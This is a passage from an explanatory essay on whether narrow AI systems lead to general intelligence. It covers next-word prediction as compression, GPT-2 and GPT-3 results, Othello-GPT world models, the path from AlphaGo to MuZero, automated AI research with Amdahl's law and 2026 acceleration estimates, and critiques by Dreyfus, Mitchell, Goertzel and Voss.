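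If the first token has a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/4, the remaining part is 1/8 wide, and picking it out takes about three bits, which is also the sum of the two losses. Training a model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to compress text, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) points out. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) traces the link back to Claude Shannon's work in 1948. Large language models compress text much better than standard programs such as gzip, though the receiver also needs a copy of the model, which is usually far bigger than the text.

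Compression matters here because a file can be shrunk only as far as the sender can find regularities in it. An almanac of planetary positions fills many pages, but a few starting values and the law of gravity are enough to regenerate it. If the shortest description of some data comes from knowing what produced the data, then so does the best prediction. This reasoning applies only to the best possible predictor, because a model can predict the planets very well without having found the law of gravity.

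### Tasks thought to need general intelligence

Researchers informally call a task "AI-complete" if they think it requires general intelligence. Fanya Montalvo used the term by analogy with the NP-complete problems of computer science, where a fast method for any one would give a fast method for all the rest. Erik Mueller, whose 1987 dissertation counted daydreaming among the AI-complete tasks, wrote that solving any one problem in AI would solve all the others. On that view, a project could produce general intelligence by working on a single task.

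Next-word prediction is a good candidate for such a task because a text can contain almost any problem that people can put into words, followed by the answer. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) use translation as an example in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2. A translation exercise can be a single string of text made up of an instruction, an English sentence and its French version. The translation loss is then the next-word loss on the French part alone, so a model with the lowest possible loss on the whole string must also have the lowest possible loss on the French. Getting near that minimum is hard. In early trials, Radford and colleagues found that large models could learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit teaching.

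The label "AI-complete" has been unreliable. Computer vision and machine translation were once standard examples, and machines now do both well, but researchers still disagree about whether any of those machines is general. A task may require general intelligence to do perfectly but much less to do well enough for customers. Similarly, the argument that prediction requires general ability gets stronger as the loss approaches its minimum, but no one knows how close the loss must get for the argument to hold.

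### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI trained GPT-2 "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of internet text, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The text came from about eight million web pages linked in Reddit posts that other users had approved. The researchers then gave the model tasks it had not been specifically trained for.

GPT-2 did best at answering questions about a passage. It scored 55 on a scale where people score 89, and matched or beat three of four systems that had trained on more than 127,000 example questions. In translation from French to English, it scored 11.5, compared with 33.5 for the best system that had learned without translated examples. Even that score surprised the researchers, because they had tried to remove foreign-language pages from the training data and found only 10 megabytes of French left. GPT-2's summaries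 scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article. It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, while the smallest version answered less than 1% correctly.

GPT-3 came a year after GPT-2 and had 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), up from 1.5 billion. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested it mainly with prompts that contained a few worked examples followed by a new case. The parameters stayed fixed during these tests, so GPT-3 could only have learned from the examples while processing the prompt.

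With such examples, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers with 100% accuracy, three-digit numbers with 80%, four-digit numbers with about 25% and five-digit numbers with about 10%. A version with 13 billion parameters got only half of the two-digit problems right. To find out whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, Brown and colleagues searched its training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17. They searched for only two ways of writing a sum, so they could have missed others, such as columns of figures. GPT-3's wrong answers are better evidence that it was calculating, because it had often failed to carry a 1, a mistake that fits faulty calculation better than faulty memory.

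Brown and colleagues also invented tasks that web pages were unlikely to contain. In one, GPT-3 had to recover a word with random punctuation inserted between its letters, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It succeeded 8% of the time with instructions alone and 67% of the time with 100 examples in the prompt. This is a modest kind of learning efficiency in a model trained only on prediction. GPT-3 also correctly answered 65% of a set of analogy questions from an old college entrance exam, compared with 57% for the average applicant. But it almost never reversed a word spelled backwards, and it did little better than chance on a hard test of whether one sentence follows from another.

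Current models have far exceeded these limits, as the mathematical proofs of 2026 show. But developers now follow next-word prediction with large amounts of reinforcement learning, much of it on mathematics and code. The newer results therefore don't show how far prediction alone would have got, and the older models are better evidence on that question.

### What a model learned from lists of moves

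It is hard to tell what a model trained on the web has worked out and what it has copied. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, avoided this problem by using the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game only as a list of squares, with no information that the squares formed a board or that discs had colours.

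In new games, Othello-GPT's top predicted move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it, which removed a quarter of the game tree. The copy's error rate on the missing games was only 0.02%.

They then tested whether the model represents the board internally. They trained a probe, a small second network, to use the numbers Othello-GPT computes on the way to its answer to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained model.

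A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited Othello-GPT's internal numbers until the probe's output showed a different colour on one square. The model's predictions changed to match the edited board, with an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 for the unedited predictions. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could reach.

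*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the model stored the board more simply than Li and colleagues had thought. The model recorded squares as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, instead of as black or white. With those labels, a much simpler probe could read the squares with over 99% accuracy. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found the board in seven other language models trained on the game.

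Later work has shown that these internal boards can be incomplete. Nanda and colleagues had already noticed that, late in the game, Othello-GPT often worked out the legal moves before it had worked out the full board, perhaps by a shortcut. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues gave Othello models new tasks that depended on the board, with a little extra training for each. The models tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. They had often recovered only enough of the board to find legal moves.

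Vafa and colleagues also trained a model on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' paths almost perfectly. When they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that was different for each of five samples of solar systems. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested 24 chess models trained on move lists against five programs designed to make them play illegal moves. Against most of the models, at least one program succeeded nearly every time.

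Prediction can therefore lead a model to reconstruct a world it has never observed, but only in as much detail as lowers the loss. Learning about anything beyond legal moves in Othello would not have lowered Othello-GPT's loss. A model trained on human writing can lower its loss by learning about far more, but the planet experiment suggests that good predictions about a subject don't always come from understanding it.

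### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Researchers can also get something general out of a narrow project by taking a system that works and removing the domain knowledge people built into it. If the system still works, the remaining method may be useful in other domains. DeepMind did this to AlphaGo in three steps.

| Program | What DeepMind removed | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games to imitate; hand-designed features of the position; quick simulated playouts to the end of the game | The rules of Go, including the fact that a rotated or mirrored board is equivalent |
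| AlphaZero (2017) | The use of symmetry; the assumption that every game has a winner; most tuning for a particular game | The rules of each game and a way to encode its board and moves |
| MuZero (2019) | The rules that the search had used to look ahead | The legal moves in the current position, a score, and a game to practise on |

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and learned by playing against itself. At each turn, it searched through possible continuations, guided by a neural network. Training then improved the network's predictions of the move the search had chosen and of the eventual winner, and the improved network guided a better search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* that it won 100 games to none against the earlier AlphaGo, which had learned from human games and defeated a champion. According to DeepMind (2017),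 after 40 days of self-play it had also overtaken AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world's top-ranked player.

AlphaZero applied nearly the same algorithm to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that it overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million. The four hours are a little misleading, because 5,000 specialised chips were generating practice games the whole time. AlphaZero trained in little time but learned inefficiently, because it needed vastly more games than any human player.

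Like AlphaGo's other successors, each trained network was still limited to its own game. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess can't play Go well.

MuZero no longer needed to be given the rules to look ahead. It learned to predict what mattered for its next decision: the reward, the likely outcome and the promising moves. DeepMind could therefore use it on Atari video games as well as board games, without writing down how each video game worked. But it still needed a numerical score and a huge amount of practice in which mistakes did no harm. Few jobs outside games offer both. Trainee surgeons, for example, can't learn through repeated failure because their mistakes can injure patients.

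Each step from AlphaGo to MuZero reduced how much people had to supply about how a game works or how to play it, but people still chose the game and defined what counted as winning. For this path to lead to AGI, the same simplification would have to keep working at higher levels, such as choosing tasks and defining success.

### Gato and six hundred tasks in one network

In 2022 DeepMind trained a single network, Gato, that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind turned the data from all these tasks into sequences of tokens, which the model learned to predict. The context determined whether it produced a word, a button press or a movement of a robot's joint.

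Gato could do about 600 tasks, and Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, argued that scaling up such models was all that remained to reach AGI. Loukides (2022), in *Closer to AGI?*, was unconvinced because Gato generally did worse than models built for one job. Its breadth had brought no clear benefit, but it was also much smaller than GPT-3, so its weak results might have come from its size and not from combining the tasks.

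Loukides also asked how many tasks a general system would need. There might be thousands or millions, and perhaps nobody could list them all. Radford and colleagues had raised a similar worry in 2019, when the most ambitious attempts to train one language system on several tasks had combined 10 and 17 tasks. They guessed that hundreds or thousands might be necessary, and doubted that people could keep building that many datasets by hand. Gato's 600 tasks were deliberately collected in this way. Next-word prediction avoids the need to collect tasks, because people had already written down examples of countless tasks for other reasons.

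### The argument from evolution

Natural selection is the one uncontested case of a narrow criterion producing general intelligence. It has no foresight and favours whatever leaves more descendants. Early humans did not have more children because of a talent for calculus or chess, but some of their descendants are good at both. Clune's proposal to let an algorithm learn the parts of an intelligent machine draws on this precedent.

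Human evolution proves that selection on one narrow criterion can produce general ability, but it gives little evidence of how likely that is. Only creatures with general minds can ask how they arose, so humans would find that evolution had produced such minds in their own past whether this happens on half of all habitable planets or on one in a trillion. Even on Earth, the same criterion mostly produced organisms without general minds, such as bacteria, grasses and beetles.

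Evolution and training also shape different things. Selection acts on genomes, and a human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to list what an adult knows, so evolution had to produce brains that learn during their lifetimes. Training sets a model's parameters directly, and they can store billions of facts, so a model can become broad without learning efficiently. GPT-3's use of examples in its prompt partly resembles learning within a lifetime. Brown and colleagues describe an outer loop, in which training builds up skills, and an inner loop, in which the model adapts to the prompt. But GPT-3 did not retain what it learned in the inner loop once the prompt was gone.

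Human ancestors also lived among predators, rivals and allies that were themselves changing, so a solution that had worked could stop working. A fixed collection of text doesn't react to the model that learns from it. Self-play gives AlphaZero an opponent that keeps improving, but only within one game.

Some of the differences favour training. Evolution relies on random mutations, while training calculates which way to adjust every parameter. Language models also learn from large amounts of writing by people who already have general intelligence, and evolution had no such examples to draw on. These advantages could let training succeed much faster than evolution did, but partly by copying the results of human thought.

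The argument from evolution does show that a simple criterion does not prevent general ability from developing. But although reproduction is a narrow criterion, almost any ability may help an animal meet it, because reproducing can depend on finding food, avoiding predators, reading the intentions of others and raising young.

### Whether predicting the web was ever narrow

The same objection applies to next-word prediction. The web contains recipes, proofs, arguments, computer programs and exam papers with answers, so a critic can say that predicting its text was never a narrow task. On this account, language models trained on a vast number of tasks that shared one scoring rule, so their broad ability is unsurprising.

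Radford and colleagues provide much of the evidence for this objection. They expected a large enough model to learn tasks from examples that occur naturally in text, so they made their dataset as varied as they could. They print some of these examples, including a web page that quotes a French sentence followed by its English translation. The game-playing systems also support the objection. Othello-GPT was also trained on next-token prediction, but on a single game, and it learned only about that game.

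The usual reply is that "narrow" describes what the trainers had to specify. They did not list the tasks, label the examples or build a module for each skill, the work that made earlier systems so laborious to extend. The writer Robin Sloan, quoted by Willison (2026), says that landmark systems such as AlphaGo each had a particular purpose, and so did language models, but that training language models unexpectedly opened up "a vast field of action & response". Sloan credits both the scale of the training and the libraries of human writing used in it. By crediting the writing, Sloan concedes part of the objection.

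A second reply is that some of GPT-3's abilities went beyond the examples in its training text. The web has few pages about words with punctuation between their letters, and it had none that used the verb "to screeg", which Brown and colleagues invented and defined as swinging a sword at something. GPT-3 produced a passable sentence in which two people "screeghed at each other for several minutes". These are small departures from the training text, and critics such as Goertzel hold that language models remain closed in scope.

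Much of this dispute is about whether "narrow" should describe the scoring rule or the data. Either way, the experiments suggest that a narrow scoring rule can produce broad ability when the data are broad, but they include no example of this with narrow data. A firm that wanted only better autocomplete, and trained its model on everything people write, could therefore move towards AGI without aiming at it. Training a model only on Go games probably could not have this effect, however well the model played.

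## The view that narrow tools for AI research lead to AGI

A narrow program can help people build a general one without becoming general itself. For example, if software that can only arrange the circuits on a computer chip leads to faster chips, researchers can train larger models on them, and one of those models may be general. People who expect AGI to arrive this way think of AI research as a collection of separate tasks. They expect narrow tools to automate these tasks one by one, each making research a little faster, until the research produces AGI.

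### Drexler's direct path

In the mid-1960s the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, which would start an "intelligence explosion". Later writers often imagined this as a single agent that rewrites itself. Drexler set out the idea of AI services in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, where he also argued that automating research and development is a more direct path.

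AI research includes inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. These tasks are only loosely connected. An engineer or a tool can improve a chip without information about how the benchmarks were written. No task requires competence at all the others, so researchers can automate the ones that tools can already do and keep doing the rest themselves.

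A self-modifying agent would need all of these abilities tightly integrated in one system, and would also have to act on its own. Drexler points out that drawing a boundary around a complicated process doesn't make it any simpler. Anyone able to build such an agent could already automate research without it. Automated research might produce the agent, but the agent wouldn't naturally be one of its components.

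The improvement is still recursive, but it happens across the whole field, so no program has to modify itself. A tool that speeds up code makes experiments faster, faster experiments lead to a better model, and the better model helps people write better tools.

In 2019, programs could search for good network designs only among options that people had defined. Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come", but he thought narrow tools could greatly speed up building, testing and combining people's ideas.

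That work matters because much of the progress in AI comes from small improvements. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, largely through many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs. Twenty-three improvements of 5% each would produce a threefold gain if their effects compounded. A tool that reliably found such improvements would be valuable even if it could do nothing else.

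### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Clune doubted that researchers could easily assemble an intelligent machine from separately invented parts, so he proposed automating the invention. His "AI-generating algorithm" would start from something simple and learn as much as possible of what a general AI needs.

The proposal extends a trend in machine learning, where learned solutions have repeatedly replaced handmade ones. In computer vision, researchers first tried to program the whole system. Then they wrote detectors for edges and textures by hand and let a learning algorithm work out how to use them. From about 2012 they had enough data and computing power to train the entire system, which performed better and was easier to apply to new problems. Clune expected learned solutions to replace the handmade parts of machine learning itself. This had begun by 2019, when a search algorithm had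 found the design of the best network on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

Clune's first "pillar" is learning a network's architecture, or pattern of connections. An outer program generates several architectures, trains a network with each, keeps the ones that score best and tries variations on them.

The second pillar is learning the learning algorithm, also called meta-learning. In ordinary training, people write the rule that adjusts a network's numbers. Meta-learning adds an outer loop that improves the rule. For example, the outer loop could try many rules on mazes that are new to the networks, and keep the rules whose networks find the exit after the fewest attempts. Because the mazes are new, this selects for efficient learning rather than skill at a particular maze.

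The third pillar is generating the environments where the system learns. A system stops improving once it has mastered its training environments, so the algorithm has to keep producing new challenges that are difficult but solvable. Clune and colleagues made a first attempt with POET, a program that generated obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers while training the walkers to cross them. Clune considered this pillar the hardest and the least studied.

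Evolution produced people without being generally intelligent, and the outer programs don't have to be generally intelligent either. But evolution required an enormous amount of computation, and Clune left open how to get the same result with less.

Drexler and Clune both want to automate research, but they expect different results. Drexler describes many tools that do bounded tasks under human supervision. Clune's algorithm would eventually produce a general machine, which its makers probably wouldn't understand.

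Laboratories have since automated much of their research in a third way, by giving coding agents jobs that people used to do. This approach overlaps somewhat with Clune's third pillar, because Genewein and colleagues think AI systems are plausibly already creating better training data for their successors.

### How the remaining tasks limit the speed-up

If tools take over only some of the research, the tasks left to people limit how fast the whole can go. Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law for the same problem in computing:

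$$S=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

Here $f$ is the share of research time that the automated tasks used to take, $s$ is how many times faster the tools do them, and $S$ is how many times faster the whole project becomes.

Suppose tools take over half the work of a 100-day project and do it ten times faster. That half now takes 5 days instead of 50, but people still need 50 days for the rest, so the project takes 55 days, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Even if the tools were instantaneous, the project would still take 50 days, so the speed-up could never exceed 2 times.

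Now suppose the tools take over 99% of the work in a project that would take people 100 days. If the tools work ten times as fast as people, they take 9.9 days and people take one day to do the rest, so the project is about 9.2 times faster. If the tools are instantaneous, the project takes one day and is 100 times faster.

Automating the last few tasks therefore speeds up research far more than automating the first few. If the tools work instantly, going from 50% to 51% automation raises the speed-up from 2 times to 2.04 times, while going from 98% to 99% raises it from 50 times to 100 times. The automated share could rise smoothly for years while the pace of research increases modestly, then sharply over the last few percentage points.

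In the first example, human work also comes to take up most of the time, accounting for 50 of the remaining 55 days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) similarly predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its staff's effort and become the bottlenecks. It also identifies computing power as a limit, which could matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. For example, adding a thousand agents won't shorten a three-month training run unless they find a faster way to do it.

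Automation can also create work. If people had to spend five days checking the output of the instantaneous tools in the 99% example, the project would take six days instead of one, and the speed-up would fall from 100 times to about 17. In another respect, the formula gives too low a speed-up, because it assumes that people keep doing research in the same way. With agents that cost little to run, a team might test fifty ideas instead of arguing over which two to test, and so need less human judgement for the same result.

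### What automated research has achieved

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is a good example of AI improving the training of AI. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Genewein and colleagues cite its faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and its improvements to chip circuits. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in the training of its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. By the formula, the overall gain was small because that calculation must have taken only about 5% of training time. A 1% saving is still worth a lot of money on a large training run.

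People can make larger gains with newer models. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up on a single task with a clear score. The study didn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

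The most detailed figures on everyday research come from OpenAI. Its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

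The agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference (running a trained model). Watching a training run mostly means noticing when something has gone wrong, whereas inference code has to be correct and fast on a lot of hardware at once.

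The 46% figure covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, presumably ones they thought agents could do, so it would be a mistake to use it in the formula as the automated share of research. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so better choices about what to delegate may explain part of the rise. Agents that fail can also waste their users' time.

According to OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of over sixty AI research tasks in six categories. Agents were doing more in every category than in January, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of their output. People still set priorities and decided which ideas to pursue.

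Anthropic publishes a measure closer to the formula's $f$, because it weights tasks by the human time they take. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. If that 26% had taken no time and nothing else had changed, research would have been 1.35 times faster.

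For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. The Rundown AI reports their main estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the team tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

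If AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress, it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Under the formula, AI would have to remove at least 42% of research time to do this, well above Anthropic's 26%. The two figures can both be right, because Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead and may have led more tasks by October. An OpenAI staff survey points to a similar gain. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. A team that does equally well with 60% of its people gets about 1.7 times as much from each person, although answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence.

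METR's estimate is uncertain too. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR also says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Still, nearly every method gives some acceleration, and the best estimate is substantial.

### Engineering and ideas

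Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*, and they judged engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas. A more direct test, described in July 2026 in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had the same result. Researchers gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all of the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the people who had written the original papers firmly rejected both attempts.

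The agents misjudged what was good enough to publish, responded unimaginatively when a research design fell short, and were bad at backing out of dead ends. They also managed resources poorly and drifted from their instructions. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the same study, argues that research benchmarks miss these problems because they consist of narrow tasks with easily verified results. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also answers no, based on early evidence from a new test, InnovationEval.

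Two papers are a small sample, and people's advantage over AI in coming up with ideas may be shrinking. The OpenAI staff interviewed for the November report said that people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but that the coding tool Codex had helped to generate key insights for pretraining its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They still complained about agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

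It isn't clear how to forecast the rest of the process from such evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls the existing data insufficient and notes that most of it depends on what companies choose to release.

### Would the last tool already be general?

Someone might object that a system able to do all of AI research would already be general, so this route assumes the AGI it is supposed to explain. Doing all of that research requires understanding vague requests, judging whether an idea is promising, writing for other people, and learning about whatever subject the next model needs to handle.

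Drexler assumes that advances in AI will allow people to automate all human tasks step by step. Since AI research consists of human tasks, it follows that AI research can be automated this way too, but a sceptic about AGI would reject the assumption. The argument is better at showing that general automation wouldn't require a self-modifying agent than at showing that general automation is possible.

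Part of the objection depends on what "general" means. A collection of research tools might do everything an AI laboratory does but be unable to teach a class or settle a divorce, so it would lack much of the breadth that AGI requires. But if it could build a competent system for either job on request, it would meet the learning definition, as Drexler's development service would.

The usual reply is that partial automation is enough, because people can do whatever the tools can't. Suppose that researchers have automated half of their work using narrow tools and no general system, and that automating each further tenth would take a year of research without the tools. If automated tasks take no time, the first of these steps takes half a year and the others take 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 years, so five years of research takes a year and a half. If the last tenth is ten times as hard to automate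 as the others, the total rises to 2.4 years. If no tool can ever do the last tenth, research levels off at ten times its old speed, and people still do that tenth themselves.

The reply works, but it makes the claim more modest, because narrow tools then bring AGI closer only if human researchers were already on a path that led there. Suppose AGI depends on a new idea, and that without the tools people would need forty years to find it and ten years of engineering to test it. Tools that made the engineering instantaneous would still leave a wait of forty years. If the path consists mostly of engineering and small improvements, as recent progress suggests, the same tools could remove most of the wait.

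The tools that now contribute most to AI research are much less narrow than the search programs of 2019, because AlphaEvolve and coding agents rely on general-purpose language models. The acceleration of 2026 is therefore good evidence that AI can speed up AI research before it can do all of it, but weak evidence that narrow AI could have sped it up.

The companies furthest along this route are pursuing this acceleration deliberately, though individual tools may have modest purposes, such as shortening a training run. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

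## The view that general intelligence is different in kind

Some philosophers and AI researchers have long doubted that AI research is on a path to AGI, however much narrow tools speed it up. They expect work on narrow systems to produce better narrow systems, and they think general intelligence needs something this work will never supply.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus accused AI researchers of a "first-step fallacy", a term he borrowed from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that first successes put researchers on a continuous path to AI, so that any improvement in a program, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

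Climbing a 30-metre tree does bring the monkey about one thirteen-millionth of the way to the moon, and a taller tree would take it further. But the monkey can climb no higher than the treetop, and climbing teaches it nothing about rockets. A measurement of progress, such as an AI system's chess rating or exam score, can therefore improve steadily under a method that will never reach the goal.

Melanie Mitchell revived the argument for the deep-learning era in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which lists four fallacies behind overconfident predictions. The first is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. For example, commentators hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM called its question-answering system Watson "a first step into cognitive systems", and GPT-3 was described as a "step toward general intelligence".

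Earlier work seen as a first step had not led to general intelligence. In the 1980s companies invested in expert systems, programs made of rules that human specialists had written down. The programs often failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists had relied on common sense they never thought to write down. Dreyfus considered common sense the obstacle that every supposed path to AI runs into. Mitchell adds that test scores can hide a machine's lack of it. Machines had beaten people on tests with names like "reading comprehension", sometimes by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions, so their scores were poor evidence that they could read.

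Pointing out the fallacy doesn't show that no path exists. Some first steps do lead to the larger goal. Engineers got from the first powered flights to airliners, for example, largely by improving aeroplanes. Mitchell's examples now give mixed evidence. Deep Blue and Watson have no descendants among today's leading systems, but OpenAI developed its current models from GPT-3 through larger networks and additional kinds of training. People who called GPT-3 a step toward general intelligence may have been right, though there was little evidence for it in 2020.

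### The core AGI hypothesis

In 2014, Goertzel gave the name "core AGI hypothesis" to the idea that creating and studying systems with broad scope and a strong ability to generalise is "at bottom qualitatively different" from creating and studying narrower ones. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) reports that most of the researchers around the AGI conferences have worked under some version of this hypothesis. People who became enthusiastic about AGI because of deep learning tend to expect instead that improving current networks will lead to AGI step by step.

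The hypothesis is about building intelligent systems. Someone can agree with Goertzel that generality comes in degrees and still think that the methods for reaching a low degree are useless for reaching a high one.

Large language models are hard to fit into this view because they don't look narrow. Goertzel therefore replaces "narrow" with "closed-scope". A closed-scope system can handle a fixed range of tasks but can't generalise to situations qualitatively different from those. For a language model, the range is some subset of the tasks that people have demonstrated on the internet. This range is wider than any individual's, so users easily mistake the model for a general system.

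Goertzel's evidence that people are more open-ended is that a hundred years ago nobody had any idea how to do many of the tasks now on the internet. A language model trained on everything people had written by 1920 might produce good letters, sermons and legal briefs. People went on to invent computer programming, but if Goertzel is right, the model would not.

That comparison is a little unfair, since humanity as a whole invented programming and most individuals invent nothing similar. Goertzel maintains, however, that even a single person adapts far better than a language model. Language models have also now produced things that were not on the internet, including the Navier–Stokes proof. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the proof was a new answer to an old kind of task, because mathematicians had already stated the problem and knew how to check a solution. That reply is reasonable,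 but it weakens the hypothesis by accepting that a closed-scope system can apparently solve problems that defeated every human expert, provided the problems are of a familiar kind. Only a model that started a kind of work nobody had done before would count against this weaker version.

Goertzel concluded in 2023 that incrementally improving language models was not a practical way to reach human-level AGI with any realistic amount of computing power, though the models might become components of an AGI system. The size of the gap depends on what "general" means. Goertzel conceded that by Nilsson's standard of how many human jobs a machine can do, a language model with a somewhat better grip on reality and the right interfaces might come "quite close". The gap is much wider if "general" means able to adapt to the unfamiliar. Krakauer and colleagues raise a related objection, that a system which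 needs more functions to solve more problems is capable without being intelligent.

### Voss's reasons

Peter Voss, who in 2002 defined general intelligence as the ability to learn anything, gives more practical reasons in *No, you can’t get from Narrow AI to AGI*, published in Towards Data Science. Some apply mainly to hand-built systems, while others still apply to models trained on nearly everything. Voss grants that developers often do the reverse, turning a fairly general design into a narrow product.

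One argument for this view is that narrow systems have incompatible designs. They use different algorithms and represent data differently, so nobody can combine them, let alone get them to support one another as the parts of a mind do. This was a serious problem for anyone hoping to join a chess program to a medical expert system, but it hardly affects a single network that learns many tasks at once, or agents that communicate in ordinary language.

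Voss also argues that the intelligence in a narrow system is really its designer's. A programmer works out how to solve a well-defined problem and writes the solution down. Voss extends this to machine learning, because people still select and label the data, choose the architecture and tune the settings for each application. Next-word prediction removed most of the labelling, and one model now serves many applications. But *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from François Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation, makes a newer form of the argument. It holds that today's reasoning models can automate a domain if the underlying model has enough knowledge of it and something can check exactly whether an answer is correct. Collecting the knowledge and building the checkers is expensive, and people do much of that work.

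Voss's boldest claim is that the abilities missing from narrow systems "can't just be 'bolted on'". Voss lists long-term and short-term memory, learning from a single example, transfer between tasks, and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). The claim is plausible for hand-built programs, since a chess engine has nowhere to attach a memory for conversations. But it has already failed at least once for trained models, when developers took language models that were poor at long chains of reasoning and used reinforcement learning to make them good at it. It is still unclear whether lasting memory can be added in the same way.

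Finally, Voss says that commercial pressure favours narrow solutions. A dedicated Go machine will always beat an equally powerful AGI at Go, so a customer who wants only Go should buy the dedicated machine, and a company needs unusual commitment to keep working on the general one. The largest AI companies now sell general-purpose models and openly say they want AGI, so commercial pressure no longer works quite as Voss described, but it may still affect which abilities improve. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that automation will follow investment, starting in domains where companies can assemble the data and computing power and expect a profit. Abilities that are hard to score or sell could lag for a long time, even in a model that is meant to be general.

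Voss adds that few teams have a workable theory of general intelligence, and that the rest are unlikely to find the right design by accident. Few teams have such a theory even now. But evolution produced general intelligence without one, and OpenAI's researchers did not fully expect what GPT-2 could do.

### What critics now say is missing

Recent critics usually name a particular ability that language models lack. This makes their claims easier to test, although they don't agree on which ability it is.

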